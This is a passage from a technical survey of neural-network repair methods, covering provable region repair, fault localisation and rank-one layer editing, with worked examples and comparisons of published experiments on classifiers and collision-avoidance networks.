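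Goldberger and colleagues measured how much minimal edits reduce the accuracy of a digit classifier that contained watermarks. These are secret images that a vendor trains a network to label in an unexpected way so that the vendor can later prove ownership. For each of 100 watermarks, they computed the smallest edit to the last layer that would change the network's answer to any other class. When they minimised the largest change to any single weight, accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to 87% on average. In the case they illustrate, this edit slightly changed almost all of the layer's 1,500 weights. Minimising the total change altered only one weight in that case, but by a large amount. Accuracy with this second measure averaged 94%, though one edit reduced it to 56%. Removing five watermarks at once lowered average accuracy to 59% with the first measure and 86% with the second.

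Including other answers in the system of inequalities protects them more directly. Hsu and colleagues tested how many are needed. Their method, WARP, edits a layer before the last without making a second copy of the network. It treats the effect of a small weight change as linear, solves for the change with the smallest sum of squares, recalculates the effect at the new weights and repeats. It stops when the actual network classifies every sentence in the repair set correctly by the required margin, which took four to six rounds in the main tests. Unlike a decoupled repair, WARP can't prove that no solution exists.

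In one test, the 108 sentences to correct were altered film reviews from AdvGLUE, an existing benchmark of sentences meant to trip up language models. The team selected those that DistilBERT, a small language model, misclassified. The model had correctly classified all of the ordinary reviews that the team used to measure the damage. The number of other reviews whose answers the edit had to preserve made an enormous difference:

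| Reviews with preserved answers | Ordinary reviews still right | New altered reviews right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

An accuracy of 0.8% is far worse than guessing between two classes. The edit probably reversed nearly all of the model's answers. The model had misclassified every sentence in the repair set, so swapping "positive" and "negative" everywhere corrects all of them. Before the edit, the model classified 20.9% of the new altered reviews correctly, and a complete swap would raise that to 79.1%, almost exactly the measured figure. The apparent generalisation in the top row is therefore worthless. Preserving more reviews reduces the damage, but it also reduces the gain on new altered sentences.

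Hsu and colleagues also gave fine-tuning the same sentences to correct and to preserve as WARP. Across two models and two tasks, both WARP and fine-tuning the whole network corrected every sentence they were given to correct. WARP was more accurate on new altered sentences in all four combinations of model and task, by 7.8 to 18.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning did slightly less damage to ordinary text in three of the four, by 1.1 to 2.2 points, so WARP no longer had a consistent advantage in locality once both methods had examples of the answers to preserve.

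## Guarantees for whole regions of inputs

A network's owner can check a repair meant to fix 752 listed photographs by running the repaired network on each one. This doesn't work for a rule such as "never advise a turn towards an aircraft within a certain distance", because the rule applies to infinitely many inputs. But for some networks, a solver can prove that an edit enforces a rule throughout a region of inputs, because the outputs at finitely many points determine whether the whole region obeys it.

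### Why the corners decide

ReLU units divide the input space into linear regions. Within a region, each unit is either always on or always off, so the output is a linear function of the input. A linear function has its highest and lowest values at the ends of a line segment, or at the corners of a polygon or polytope (a polygon's counterpart in more dimensions). So if the outputs at all the corners satisfy a set of linear inequalities, the outputs everywhere in between do too.

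Sotoudeh and Thakur use this to turn a rule for a region into a list of points. It works in their decoupled networks because editing the value copy never moves the boundaries between linear regions. The corners therefore stay in place, and the solver can treat them like any other repair set.

Suppose the output of the earlier small network, which computes $-\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1)$ for positive $x$, has to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The original output starts at −0.5, falls to −1 at $x=1$ and stays there. The boundary at $x=1$ splits the interval into two pieces, one from 0.5 to 1 and the other from 1 to 1.5. The point 1 counts twice, as an end of each piece, because the output of a decoupled network can jump there and has to be within the required range on both sides. As before, $a$ is the change to the first unit's weight, and $b$ and $c$ are the changes to the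 second unit's weight and constant.

| Point | Output after the edit | With $a=-0.2$ and $b=c=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $-0.5-0.5a$ | −0.4 |
| 1, from the left | $-1-a$ | −0.8 |
| 1, from the right | $-1-a+b+c$ | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | $-1-1.5a+1.5b+c$ | −0.7 |

Changing one weight by −0.2 therefore corrects the whole interval. No other value of $a$ works, because the rule requires $a \ge -0.2$ at 0.5 and $a \le -0.2$ at 1. If the upper limit were −0.45 instead of −0.4, this layer would have no repair.

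The number of linear regions grows quickly with the dimension. A single layer of 100 ReLU units cuts a line into at most 101 pieces, a plane into at most 5,051, and a five-dimensional space into at most about 79 million. For a network with $m$ units, Sotoudeh and Thakur expect roughly $m^n$ regions in $n$ dimensions, and the worst case is exponential. Their software can list the regions along a line in a large network, or on a plane in a medium-sized one.

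### Digits in fog

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested repairs along lines using a handwritten-digit classifier with 88,010 parameters. Before repair, it classified 96.5% of ordinary test digits correctly, but only 19.5% of the same digits under artificial fog. Each line in the repair set joined a clear digit to its foggy version, so the points in between showed the digit under every intermediate amount of fog. The repaired network had to classify all of them correctly. With 100 lines, the solver had to satisfy constraints at 16,024 points, so an average line crossed about 80 linear regions.

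For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on an equal number of random points from the lines, at two learning rates. The table gives the gain on unseen foggy digits and the drawdown on clear ones, in percentage points.

| Lines | Repair of layer 2: gain / drawdown | Repair of layer 3: gain / drawdown | Fine-tuning at 0.01: gain / drawdown | Fine-tuning at 0.05: gain / drawdown |
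|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.7 / 1.3 | 32.1 / 5.7 | 27.5 / 8.3 | 4.2 / 56.0 |
| 25 | 35.5 / 1.8 | 38.3 / 5.5 | 51.0 / 3.8 | 22.4 / 36.5 |
| 50 | 38.3 / 2.6 | 44.5 / 5.9 | 55.8 / 4.7 | diverged |
| 100 | 42.9 / 2.4 | 46.0 / 5.9 | 60.0 / 3.2 | 37.7 / 31.4 |

With ten lines, repair gained more than fine-tuning and did less damage. With 25 or more, fine-tuning at the lower rate gained 11 to 18 points more than either repair, and its drawdown was between those of the two repairs. It was also faster, taking under two seconds for 100 lines, while repair took 18 seconds for layer 3 and 11 minutes for layer 2. At the higher rate, fine-tuning on 50 lines produced a network no better than guessing.

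An owner who can try several learning rates and measure the results on foggy digits would therefore do better to fine-tune. The repair's guarantee covers the 100 lines, but a new foggy digit almost never lies on any of them.

### Slices of an aircraft rule

The second experiment used a collision-avoidance network with 13,350 parameters. The network takes five numbers describing the situation of two aircraft and chooses one of five advisories. In certain situations a safety rule permits only two of these advisories, and the network sometimes broke that rule.

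The method requires linear inequalities, but the rule permits either of two advisories, which cannot be written as a set of linear inequalities. At each corner, Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required whichever permitted advisory the original network had preferred. The rule also covers a five-dimensional region, which their software could not handle, so they repaired ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations, with over 150,000 corner points in total. The solver found a repair of the last layer and proved that no other single layer had one.

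They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with the one-layer version from their photograph test. The last column gives the one-layer version's results for the final two layers, except that the range of errors covers all of that version's runs.

| | Repair | Fine-tuning | One-layer fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on sampled points from the slices (3 before) | 0 | 181 | 10–50 |
| Unseen violations corrected, out of 5,466 | 5,176 | 5,250 | 5,466 |
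| Correct answers broken, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 | under 1% |
| Time | 21 seconds | stopped after 78 minutes | under 3 seconds |

Ordinary fine-tuning did badly, but one-layer fine-tuning corrected every unseen violation and broke few other answers. It still left more errors on the slices than there were at the start, which is a failure if the rule must hold without exception. The sampling put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because the random points drawn from the slices for training included only three violations, while the researchers kept thousands of others for testing.

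The proof covers only the ten slices. Each slice is a two-dimensional plane with no volume in the five-dimensional input space, so a real encounter between two aircraft will almost never fall exactly on one. Outside the slices, the only evidence is the test sample, where the repaired network still broke the rule in 290 of the 5,466 cases.

### Patching one linear region at a time

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged. It finds the linear region that contains a misclassified input and adds a small patch network that is active almost only in that region. A linear program finds the smallest linear correction $p(x)$ that makes the network's output satisfy the rule throughout the region. Fu and Li rewrite this program in an equivalent form, its dual, to avoid listing the region's corners.

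A second part, the support network, switches the correction on and off. Let $s$ measure how far an input lies inside one boundary of the region, with negative values outside. For each boundary the support network computes

$$\max(0, \gamma s + 1) - \max(0, \gamma s),$$

which is 1 inside and falls to 0 at a distance of $1/\gamma$ outside. It combines these values into a number $g$ that equals 1 only if the input is inside every boundary. The patch then adds

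$$\max(0,\; p + Kg - K) - \max(0,\; -p + Kg - K)$$

to the output, where $K$ is at least as large as $p$ ever gets in either direction. When $g$ is 1 this equals $p$, and when $g$ is 0 it equals 0.

Suppose the small network takes inputs from −1 to 2. Its output is −1 for $x$ from 1 to 2, but is required to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 there. The smallest correction adds 0.2. With $\gamma = 10$ and $K = 0.2$, the patch adds 0.2 for $x$ from 1 to 2, 0.1 at $x = 0.95$ and nothing below 0.9. Unlike a decoupled repair, it causes no jump in the output.

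Fu and Li prove that if $\gamma$ is large enough, the patch changes nothing in regions that don't touch the repaired one and never makes a neighbouring region break a rule it obeyed before. They give no formula for how large $\gamma$ has to be, leaving that for future work. So an owner who picks a value can't tell from the theorem whether the guarantee applies.

One test of REASSURE used a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. The network was supposed to advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, but it broke this rule in 87 linear regions. REASSURE and the decoupled method both repaired all of them. Accuracy was 97.9% before the repair, 97.8% after REASSURE and 85.6% after the decoupled repair of the first layer. In 79 regions, the network satisfied the mirror-image rule for aircraft on the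 right. REASSURE broke none of these regions in any test. Decoupled repairs of the first layer broke up to 8% of them, and decoupled repairs of the last layer broke up to 66%.

However, the patches hardly generalise. On Fu and Li's 100 misclassified digits, REASSURE raised test accuracy by one percentage point, and those digits themselves account for the whole gain. An image of a digit has 784 pixel values, and the linear regions are apparently so small that two images almost never share one.

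In their AlexNet test, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late layer. It corrected the classifications of all 50 photographs and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 14.2 for the decoupled repair. But the patched regions then contain hidden features instead of photographs, so the guarantee that distant inputs keep their outputs no longer applies to the photographs.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) note in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that the REASSURE software returns a wrong network without reporting a failure if inputs in the same linear region need incompatible corrections. They also report that patching 500 linear regions enlarged a digit classifier from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and that the patched network needed a minute on a graphics processor to classify one image.

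### Making a region linear

Tao and colleagues' method, APRNN, changes the weights of an ordinary network without adding anything to it. Such an edit can move the boundaries between linear regions, and then correct outputs at the corners no longer guarantee correct outputs throughout the region. One of their examples requires an output between 0 and 0.4 for every $x$ from 1.5 to 3. An edit based only on the two endpoints makes the output 0.35 at 1.5 and 0.40 at 3, but at $x=2$, where a unit switches on, the output is 0.53, which is above the limit.

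APRNN therefore adds inequalities that keep each unit either on at every corner of the region or off at every corner. A unit that is on at every corner is on throughout the region, provided the layers before it are linear there. The method does this layer by layer until the network is linear over the whole region, and then solves for an edit that gives the required outputs. In the example, it first changes the troublesome unit from $\max(0, x-2)$ to $\max(0, 0.75x-2.25)$, which is zero up to 3. After a second edit, to the output layer, the output rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4. If the solver finds no solution, a repair may still exist, because a different choice of which units are on might work.

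Tao and colleagues used this method to repair the aircraft network from the earlier experiment for its entire valid input space. They divided the five-dimensional space into 27,600 pieces, and after 102 seconds had a network that provably satisfies all five of its safety rules. The proof does not cover the quality of the advice where the rules allow several answers.

Repairing only part of the input space can cause new violations elsewhere. In another test, they repaired 24 small boxes in which the same network broke a rule. The repair also corrected all 169,625 violations in a separate sample. But of nearly 284 million sampled points that had obeyed the rules, about 1.7 million (0.60%) broke one after the repair.

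APRNN has to list every corner, and a box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ of them. Allowing 16 pixels of a digit image to vary independently gives 65,536 corners, and the repair took 3.7 hours. Allowing all 784 pixels to vary would give $2^{784}$ corners.

A region with few corners is manageable even in 784 dimensions. Tao and colleagues took five misclassified foggy eights and turned each to seven angles between −30° and 30°. For each eight, they required the network to classify every blend of its seven pictures correctly, and the repair took 59 seconds. The proof did not cover real rotations between those angles, because a blend of an upright eight and one turned by 10° looks like a double exposure, not like an eight turned by 5°. When the team tested the same five digits turned in steps of one degree, the repair had raised accuracy from 35.8% to 99.3%, but some rotations still failed.

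### Training first and proving afterwards

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, obtain a guarantee with gradient training. Their method, ProRepair, trains the early layers whatever the error, so it is a form of fine-tuning and not a direct edit. For a single misclassified input it has three steps:

1. It divides the network into early layers, which compute features, and later layers, which turn the features into a class.
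2. It looks for a small box of features to which the later layers provably give the correct class. The search starts at the features of the misclassified input and moves the box until the proof succeeds.
3. It trains the early layers until they map the input into this box. The later layers stay as they were.

The preimage of the correct class is the set of all features that lead to that class, and the box is a small part of this set that is easy to compute with.

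ProRepair proves properties of a whole box of inputs by enclosing each ReLU unit's output between two straight lines. If a unit's sum $z$ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. This bound is loose, since it allows an output of 0.5 at $z=0$, where the true output is 0. Dividing the range at zero makes the bounds exact, because the unit outputs 0 on one side and $z$ on the other.

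For a region of inputs, the method uses such bounds to estimate where the network breaks the rule most badly, and corrects that point by training. It then tries to verify the whole region. If this fails, it cuts the region in half along the input that seems to matter most and repeats the process on each half. It returns a network only when it has verified every piece, and stops without one if there are more than 10,000 pieces.

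Ma and colleagues applied this to 36 aircraft networks that broke one safety rule. ProRepair corrected all 36, in 1 to 21 seconds each, while APRNN corrected eight. APRNN failed on the network that Tao and colleagues had repaired for all five rules. Ma and colleagues gave APRNN somewhat more than 500 pieces, compared with Tao and colleagues' 27,600, so a finer division might have let it correct some of the other networks too. The data for these networks aren't public, and Ma and colleagues report no accuracy for the repaired versions, so it's unclear how much the rest of the advice changed.

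The two teams also disagree about how much accuracy a digit classifier loses when APRNN repairs it for regions where 16 pixels may vary. Tao and colleagues found a drawdown below 0.5 points in every case, whereas Ma and colleagues found losses of up to 20.1 points. ProRepair handled the same kind of region in under a second with little loss of accuracy, and succeeded on regions with up to 18 times as many dimensions.

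In a test with listed inputs, Ma and colleagues gave four methods the same 100 foggy digits to correct:

| | Clear digits right | Other foggy digits right | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 96.3% | 23.2% | – |
| Decoupled repair | 89.4% | 30.0% | 5 |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 23.2% | 2,115 |
| APRNN | 93.7% | 56.2% | 159 |
| ProRepair | 94.5% | 81.9% | 1.4 |

ProRepair's lead is large, but the test did not include ordinary fine-tuning. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment, fine-tuning at the better learning rate gained 60.0 points on foggy digits, about the same as ProRepair's 58.7. The comparison is rough because the networks and repair sets differed, but it suggests that much of ProRepair's gain comes from gradient training rather than the proof.

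### How large a network and how exact a proof

The networks with proofs for whole regions are much smaller than the largest ones with repairs of listed inputs:

| Method | Regions it can handle in practice | Largest network with a repaired region | Largest network with repaired inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled repair | lines and two-dimensional slices | digit classifier, 88,010 parameters | SqueezeNet, 727,626 |
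| REASSURE | single linear regions | digit classifier, about 270,000 | AlexNet, about 60 million |
| APRNN | polytopes with few enough corners to list | digit classifier, 150,210 | VGG19, 143.7 million |
| ProRepair | boxes | small convolutional networks | ResNet-18 and VGG16 |

The table lists each team's own experiments. Tao and colleagues corrected VGG19's misclassifications of 50 photographs in about an hour, with a drawdown of 0.7 points.

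The corner argument fails for vision transformers because their attention layers multiply hidden values by one another and apply a softmax, so the output is not linear in any region. Many transformers also use a smooth activation function called GELU. Tao and colleagues corrected 100 foggy digits in a small GELU network, but its accuracy on clear digits fell by 42 points. PRoViT avoids these problems by editing only the final layer, which is linear, and its guarantee covers the listed images. The corner argument would also work for a region of that layer's input features, but it is hard to tell which photographs such a region contains. Bounds like ProRepair's do not require linear regions, and according to Ma and colleagues, verifiers of this type can handle networks with around 100,000 units.

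A proof for a region also needs a precise description of the region. An aircraft rule is easy to describe this way because it sets limits on distances and speeds. In 2026, Lv and colleagues could also describe the box around a new obstacle and verify their controllers throughout it. But no such limits on pixel values describe "a squirrel at a feeder". The image experiments instead used blends of existing pictures or small changes to individual pixels, and a proof about those doesn't cover new photographs of squirrels.

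Rounding can make a guarantee fail even when its proof is correct, because the theorems treat weights and outputs as exact real numbers. In the first example of this section, the repaired weight has to be exactly 0.8, which a computer cannot store exactly in binary. The nearest 16-bit number is about 0.7998, which makes the output at $x=0.5$ about −0.3999, just above the permitted maximum of −0.4. Gurobi, the solver used by all three solver-based methods, is also inexact. By default, it accepts solutions that violate an inequality by up to a millionth.

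REASSURE's patches can fail completely in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose $\gamma$ is 10,000 and an input lies 0.3 inside a boundary. The support network then subtracts 3,000 from 3,001, but 16-bit numbers of this size are 2 apart, so 3,001 rounds to 3,000. The result is 0 instead of 1, which switches the patch off inside the region it should correct.

For a classifier, the usual protection is a margin. If the correct logit exceeds every other logit at every corner by more than rounding can change the difference, the proof also holds on the deployed hardware. Near a value of 20, adjacent 16-bit numbers are about 0.016 apart, so rounding the final logits can erase a lead of 0.007, and rounding in earlier layers adds to the error. A larger margin makes the inequalities harder to satisfy. In the first example, only one value of $a$ works, so requiring any margin would leave the layer without a repair.

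## Finding and adjusting the weights behind an error

Sotoudeh and Thakur could find the best layer to edit only by trying them all. With other direct-editing methods, researchers try to identify where to make the change beforehand. They first rank weights or units by their apparent responsibility for the failures, a step called fault localisation. They then adjust only the highest-ranked ones, often a few hundred weights out of millions.

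None of these methods guarantees a correction. The second step, adjusting the weights, is usually a random search, which may stop before it corrects the error and can't prove that no correction exists. The edited network also has to be tested to find out what else the edit changed.

### Ranking by gradients and activations

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduces Arachne, which ranks the weights of the last layer on two measures. The first is the size of the loss gradient on the failing inputs, $|\partial L/\partial w_{ij}|$. The second is the forward impact, $o_i w_{ij}$, which is the amount the weight currently contributes to logit $j$. Here $o_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the previous layer.

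The network classifies the earlier picture of a dog, which has the features (1, 2), as a cat with 55% probability. The cat weights are (1, 0) and the dog weights are (0, 0.4).

| Weight | Gradient size | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|
| cat, first feature | 0.55 | 1 |
| cat, second feature | 1.10 | 0 |
| dog, first feature | 0.55 | 0 |
| dog, second feature | 1.10 | 0.8 |

Arachne keeps the Pareto front, the set of weights for which no other weight is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Here it keeps the first cat weight and the second dog weight. The second dog weight is also the one that the smallest possible edit changed.

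A weight that contributes a lot to an error may contribute just as much to correct answers. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, therefore subtract one from the other:

$$\text{score}(w_i) = \underset{\text{failing inputs}}{\text{average}} |N_i w_i| - \underset{\text{correct inputs}}{\text{average}} |N_i w_i|,$$

where $N_i$ is the value that the weight multiplies. In their example, a unit has two incoming weights, 2 and −1.5. On the failing input, the two products have sizes of 5 and 4.13. On four correctly classified inputs they average 3 and 1.31, so the scores are 2 and 2.81. The method changes the second weight, even though its product is smaller.

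RepTran adapts Arachne's measures to vision transformers. It works on two fully connected layers in the network's final block, which are connected through 3,072 hidden units. For each weight, it multiplies both of Arachne's measures by a score for the hidden unit that the weight connects to. This score is the unit's average activation on the misclassified inputs, multiplied by the difference in the unit's variability between correctly classified and misclassified inputs. *RepTran* also reports that leaving out the variability difference did not significantly change the results.

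### Causal effects and Shapley values

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. A ReLU unit whose sum is −0.01 has an output of 0 and a gradient of 0, yet forcing its output to 5 might change the predicted class. CARE, a method from Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, measures such larger changes. It computes

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(x = \beta)\,],$$

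where $y$ is a measure of the misbehaviour and $do(x = \beta)$ means holding unit $x$ at the value $\beta$ whatever its inputs are. The program runs a sample of inputs through the altered network, averages $y$, and repeats this for every hidden unit. It then selects the top 10%. For a network with 139 units that predicts incomes, this took two minutes and selected 13 units.

Sun, Sun and colleagues argue that gradients reflect only statistical correlations. That seems too harsh, because a gradient also describes the effect of an intervention, though an infinitesimal one. The review *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) describes a later method, CCBR, that also looks for faulty units by causal analysis, using counterfactuals.

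Testing units one at a time can miss the effects of units that act together. A unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is its average contribution over every order in which the units could be switched on. Suppose the logit for a wrong class is 0 with units A and B both off, 2 with only A on, 1 with only B on, and 5 with both on. A adds 2 if it is switched on first and 4 if second, so its Shapley value is 3. B adds 1 if first and 3 if second, so its value is 2.

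The number of orders explodes as units are added, so Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, use an approximation called Deep SHAP, which needs a single backward pass through the network. Their method, SHARPEN, first ranks the layers and then the units within the most suspicious ones. They explain it with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training, so that any picture with a certain trigger, such as a small square in the corner, receives a class of the attacker's choosing. The score of unit $j$ is

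$$\left| S_j^{\text{faulty}} - S_j^{\text{clean}} \right|,$$

the difference between its Shapley values in the attacked network and in a copy from before the attack. An owner who still has a clean copy could simply use that instead. For other defects, the method contrasts failing inputs with ordinary ones.

### Searching for new values

Once a method has chosen the weights, it needs new values for them. CARE and the first version of Arachne use particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is one complete set of candidate values, $x$, and moves with a velocity $v$:

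$$v \leftarrow \omega v + r_1 (p - x) + r_2 (g - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v.$$

Here $p$ is the best position the particle has found, $g$ is the best position any particle has found, $\omega$ slows the particle down, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its velocity is 0.1, then with $p = 0.7$, $g = 1.0$, $\omega = 0.8$, $r_1 = 0.2$ and $r_2 = 0.3$, the new velocity is 0.27 and the weight becomes 0.77.

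RepTran and the revised paper on Arachne (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) use differential evolution instead. This method adds a scaled difference between two candidates to a third, mixes the result with an existing candidate, and keeps whichever is better. SHARPEN uses CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a normal distribution and gradually learns which weights should change together.

All of these searches need an objective that says which candidate is better. RepTran maximises

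$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{C} S + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{M} S,$$

where $C$ contains inputs that the original network classified correctly and $M$ contains the misclassified ones. $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and $1/(1+L)$ for a wrong one with loss $L$, so a near miss earns more than a confident error. Suppose $C$ has 200 inputs, $M$ has 20, and every wrong answer has a loss of 1.5, which gives $S = 0.4$.

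| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Correct answers broken, out of 200 | 80 | 0 |
| Average of $S$ over $C$ | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Average of $S$ over $M$ | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Fitness with $\alpha = 1$ | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| Fitness with $\alpha = 10$ | 10.16 | 8.60 |

With $\alpha = 10$, RepTran's usual setting, the search ranks edit A higher because one correction outweighs up to 100 broken answers. In RepTran's tests, results did not differ significantly for values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 10, so real candidate edits may rarely involve such an extreme trade-off.

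These searches can score candidates directly by the number of correct answers, which gradient training can't do because that number changes in jumps. But they have to run every candidate on all the inputs. Arachne tries 100 candidates in each of up to 100 rounds, so correcting one error while protecting 200 other answers can take about two million classifications.

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on three image classifiers whose training they had stopped early, at 85 to 87% accuracy on the training data. They ran it 30 times on each network, each time to correct one misclassified training image, and it succeeded in 20%, 63% and 37% of the runs. In another test, they gave it five pictures of cats that a network had classified as dogs. Its edits reduced this confusion by 21.3% on new pictures, but also made the network misclassify some dogs.

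### Solvers and gradient steps

NNrepair replaces the search with a constraint solver. In the earlier example, the unit with the weights 2 and −1.5 is on for the failing input, but it is off for all the correctly classified inputs of the same class. The two incoming values are 2.5 and 2.75, so switching the unit off requires a change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$2 \times 2.5 + (-1.5 + \delta) \times 2.75 \le 0.$$

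Any $\delta$ below about −0.32 works. The solver chose −0.4, which corrects the class and leaves the other listed answers as they were.

The method makes a separate "expert" network for each class and then combines them, for example by voting or by averaging their changes. When the method edits the last layer, the solver guarantees that each expert classifies its own listed inputs correctly, but combining the experts can lose this guarantee. When it edits an earlier layer, the solver guarantees only that certain units are on or off, which makes the right class likely. Usman and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy improved by at most 0.2 points. On a digit classifier with a backdoor, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 10.4% to 55.9%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell by 3.1 points.

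I-REPAIR applies ordinary gradient steps to only the chosen weights. One backward pass shows which way to adjust each of them, so a step takes much less computation than a round of search. Restricting the steps to these weights does not by itself protect the network's other answers. In Sun, Chen and colleagues' tests on the VGG13 network, I-REPAIR nearly eliminated three backdoors but lowered accuracy by 4 to 28%.

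### Two studies from 2026

*RepTran* used 18 test cases from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Each case targeted one kind of mistake, such as labeling pictures of one class as another specific class, and supplied between 14 and 56 misclassified pictures for the repair. The study measured the results on separate pictures and averaged them over five runs.

| Method | Weights changed | Targeted errors corrected | Correct answers broken |
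|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The two percentages in the first row can't be compared directly because they refer to very different numbers of pictures. A test set contained only 8 to 42 of the targeted errors and around 9,000 correct answers. The reported rates imply that an average RepTran edit corrected about 15 targeted errors and broke about 130 correct answers. In the worst case, it corrected 12 and broke about 490. These rates leave out any untargeted errors the edits may have corrected. Even so, an owner would want such an edit only if the targeted mistakes were much more harmful than others.

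Sun, Chen and colleagues tested SHARPEN on three problems other than ordinary misclassification. On three image classifiers with backdoors, it cut the attacks' success rate by 87 to 100%. Accuracy usually changed little, although it fell by 11% in one case and rose by 7% in another. Repairs took 80 seconds on average, compared with almost four hours for CARE, mostly because CARE took so long on the largest network.

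The second problem was adversarial inputs, pictures with tiny changes designed to cause an error. SHARPEN cut their success rate by 95% on one network and 99.8% on another, while reducing accuracy by less than 1%. The test pictures came from the same collection as those in the repair set, so the result doesn't show how well the repaired networks would resist a new attack designed for them. In the third problem, two small networks that predict incomes and credit risk gave different results to different groups of people. The edits reduced a measure of this unfairness by 78% on average, but also reduced accuracy by 1.8%.

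All the attacks on a given network pushed pictures towards a single class, such as "airplane". The resulting errors may be easier to correct than ordinary ones, since weakening the units that favour that class could be enough.

### Whether an error sits in a few weights

The ranking matters. Arachne corrected nothing when it adjusted random weights of the last layer. SHARPEN's search cut one backdoor's success rate by 99% with the top-ranked units, but by 0.5% with random units and 0.05% with the lowest-ranked ones. A different search algorithm reduced unfairness about as well as CMA-ES when both used the top-ranked units.

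CARE's results are more mixed. The table gives the average reduction in misbehaviour, followed by the accuracy lost in percentage points.

| Problem | Causal ranking | Gradient ranking | Random units | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | 62% / 1.5 | 74% / 17.8 | 74% / 11.8 | 68% / 20.1 |
| Backdoors | 99% / −0.1 | 27% / 0.2 | 6% / 2.3 | 36% / 0.4 |
| Aircraft safety rules | 99.8% / 0.0 | 36% / 0.0 | 24% / 0.0 | 74% / 0.0 |

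Adjusting random units reduced unfairness more than using the causal ranking did, but it also reduced accuracy far more. A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, so damaging a network indiscriminately can look like repairing it. The last column, for the search over all units, is also hard to interpret because Sun, Sun and colleagues gave that search no more time than the search over a tenth of the units, and it had not finished. Part of the benefit of a ranking may therefore come from having fewer values to search, regardless of where the error lies.

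If the chosen weights outperform random ones, that shows they influence the output, but not that they contain the error. *RepTran* includes a more demanding comparison, with a version of Arachne that selects the same number of weights as RepTran. With 472 weights on CIFAR-100, the two methods scored 0.908 and 0.914 on a combined measure of errors corrected and correct answers preserved, while random weights scored 0.141. Yet the two methods selected mostly different weights. At the median overlap, two lists of 472 would share only about 109. Different sets of weights can evidently support equally good corrections, so a successful edit doesn't show that the error was located in the weights it changed.

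Faults in the training settings, such as a wrong learning rate, also have several valid fixes. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of known faults that existing tools identified. The best tool's average rose from 31% to 61% when the researchers also counted alternative fixes that worked as well as the known one.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested the assumption that locating a fact in a language model shows where to edit it. The study used causal tracing, which disrupts the input, restores the original hidden values at one place, and measures how far the right answer recovers. For each fact, it compared the recovery at a given layer with the success of an edit to the same layer. The tracing results were a poor guide to where an edit would work. The study covered only stored facts and one kind of tracing, so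 other scores may still predict where to edit a classifier.

Editing a weight can correct an error even if that weight did not cause it. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that the weight with the greatest impact is not necessarily the cause, and their revised paper says the aim is to find weights that Arachne can patch effectively. For example, a network may classify a squirrel at a feeder as a hummingbird because an early layer responds too strongly to feeders. Strengthening the last layer's connection between a bushy-tail feature and the squirrel logit can still correct the classification.

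## Writing a new response into one layer

If an engineer can specify what one layer should output for the features of a misclassified input, a formula gives the weight change without a search or solver. Many weight changes would produce this output, and the formula gives the one that least alters the layer's outputs for a chosen set of other inputs.

### A layer as a memory

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) treat a layer that multiplies a list of incoming features $k$ by its table of weights $W$ as a memory, in which $k$ is a key and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under it. Working with networks that generate pictures, they changed the value stored under the features of tower tops, which made trees grow out of church towers in every new picture.

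To store a new value $v$ under the key $k$, the edited weights $W'$ have to satisfy $W'k = v$. Let the columns of $K$ be other keys, whose values should stay the same. The best edit minimises the total squared change in those values:

$$\min_{W'} \lVert (W'-W)K \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v.$$

At the minimum, the method of Lagrange multipliers requires $(W'-W)C = \Lambda k^\top$. Here $C = KK^\top$ summarises the keys to be preserved, and $\Lambda$ is a column of unknown numbers. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives $W' - W = \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top$, and the requirement $W'k = v$ then determines $\Lambda$. The result is

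$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

$v - Wk$ is the gap between the desired output and the current one. Every row of the change is a multiple of the same list, $C^{-1}k$, so the edit is rank-one.

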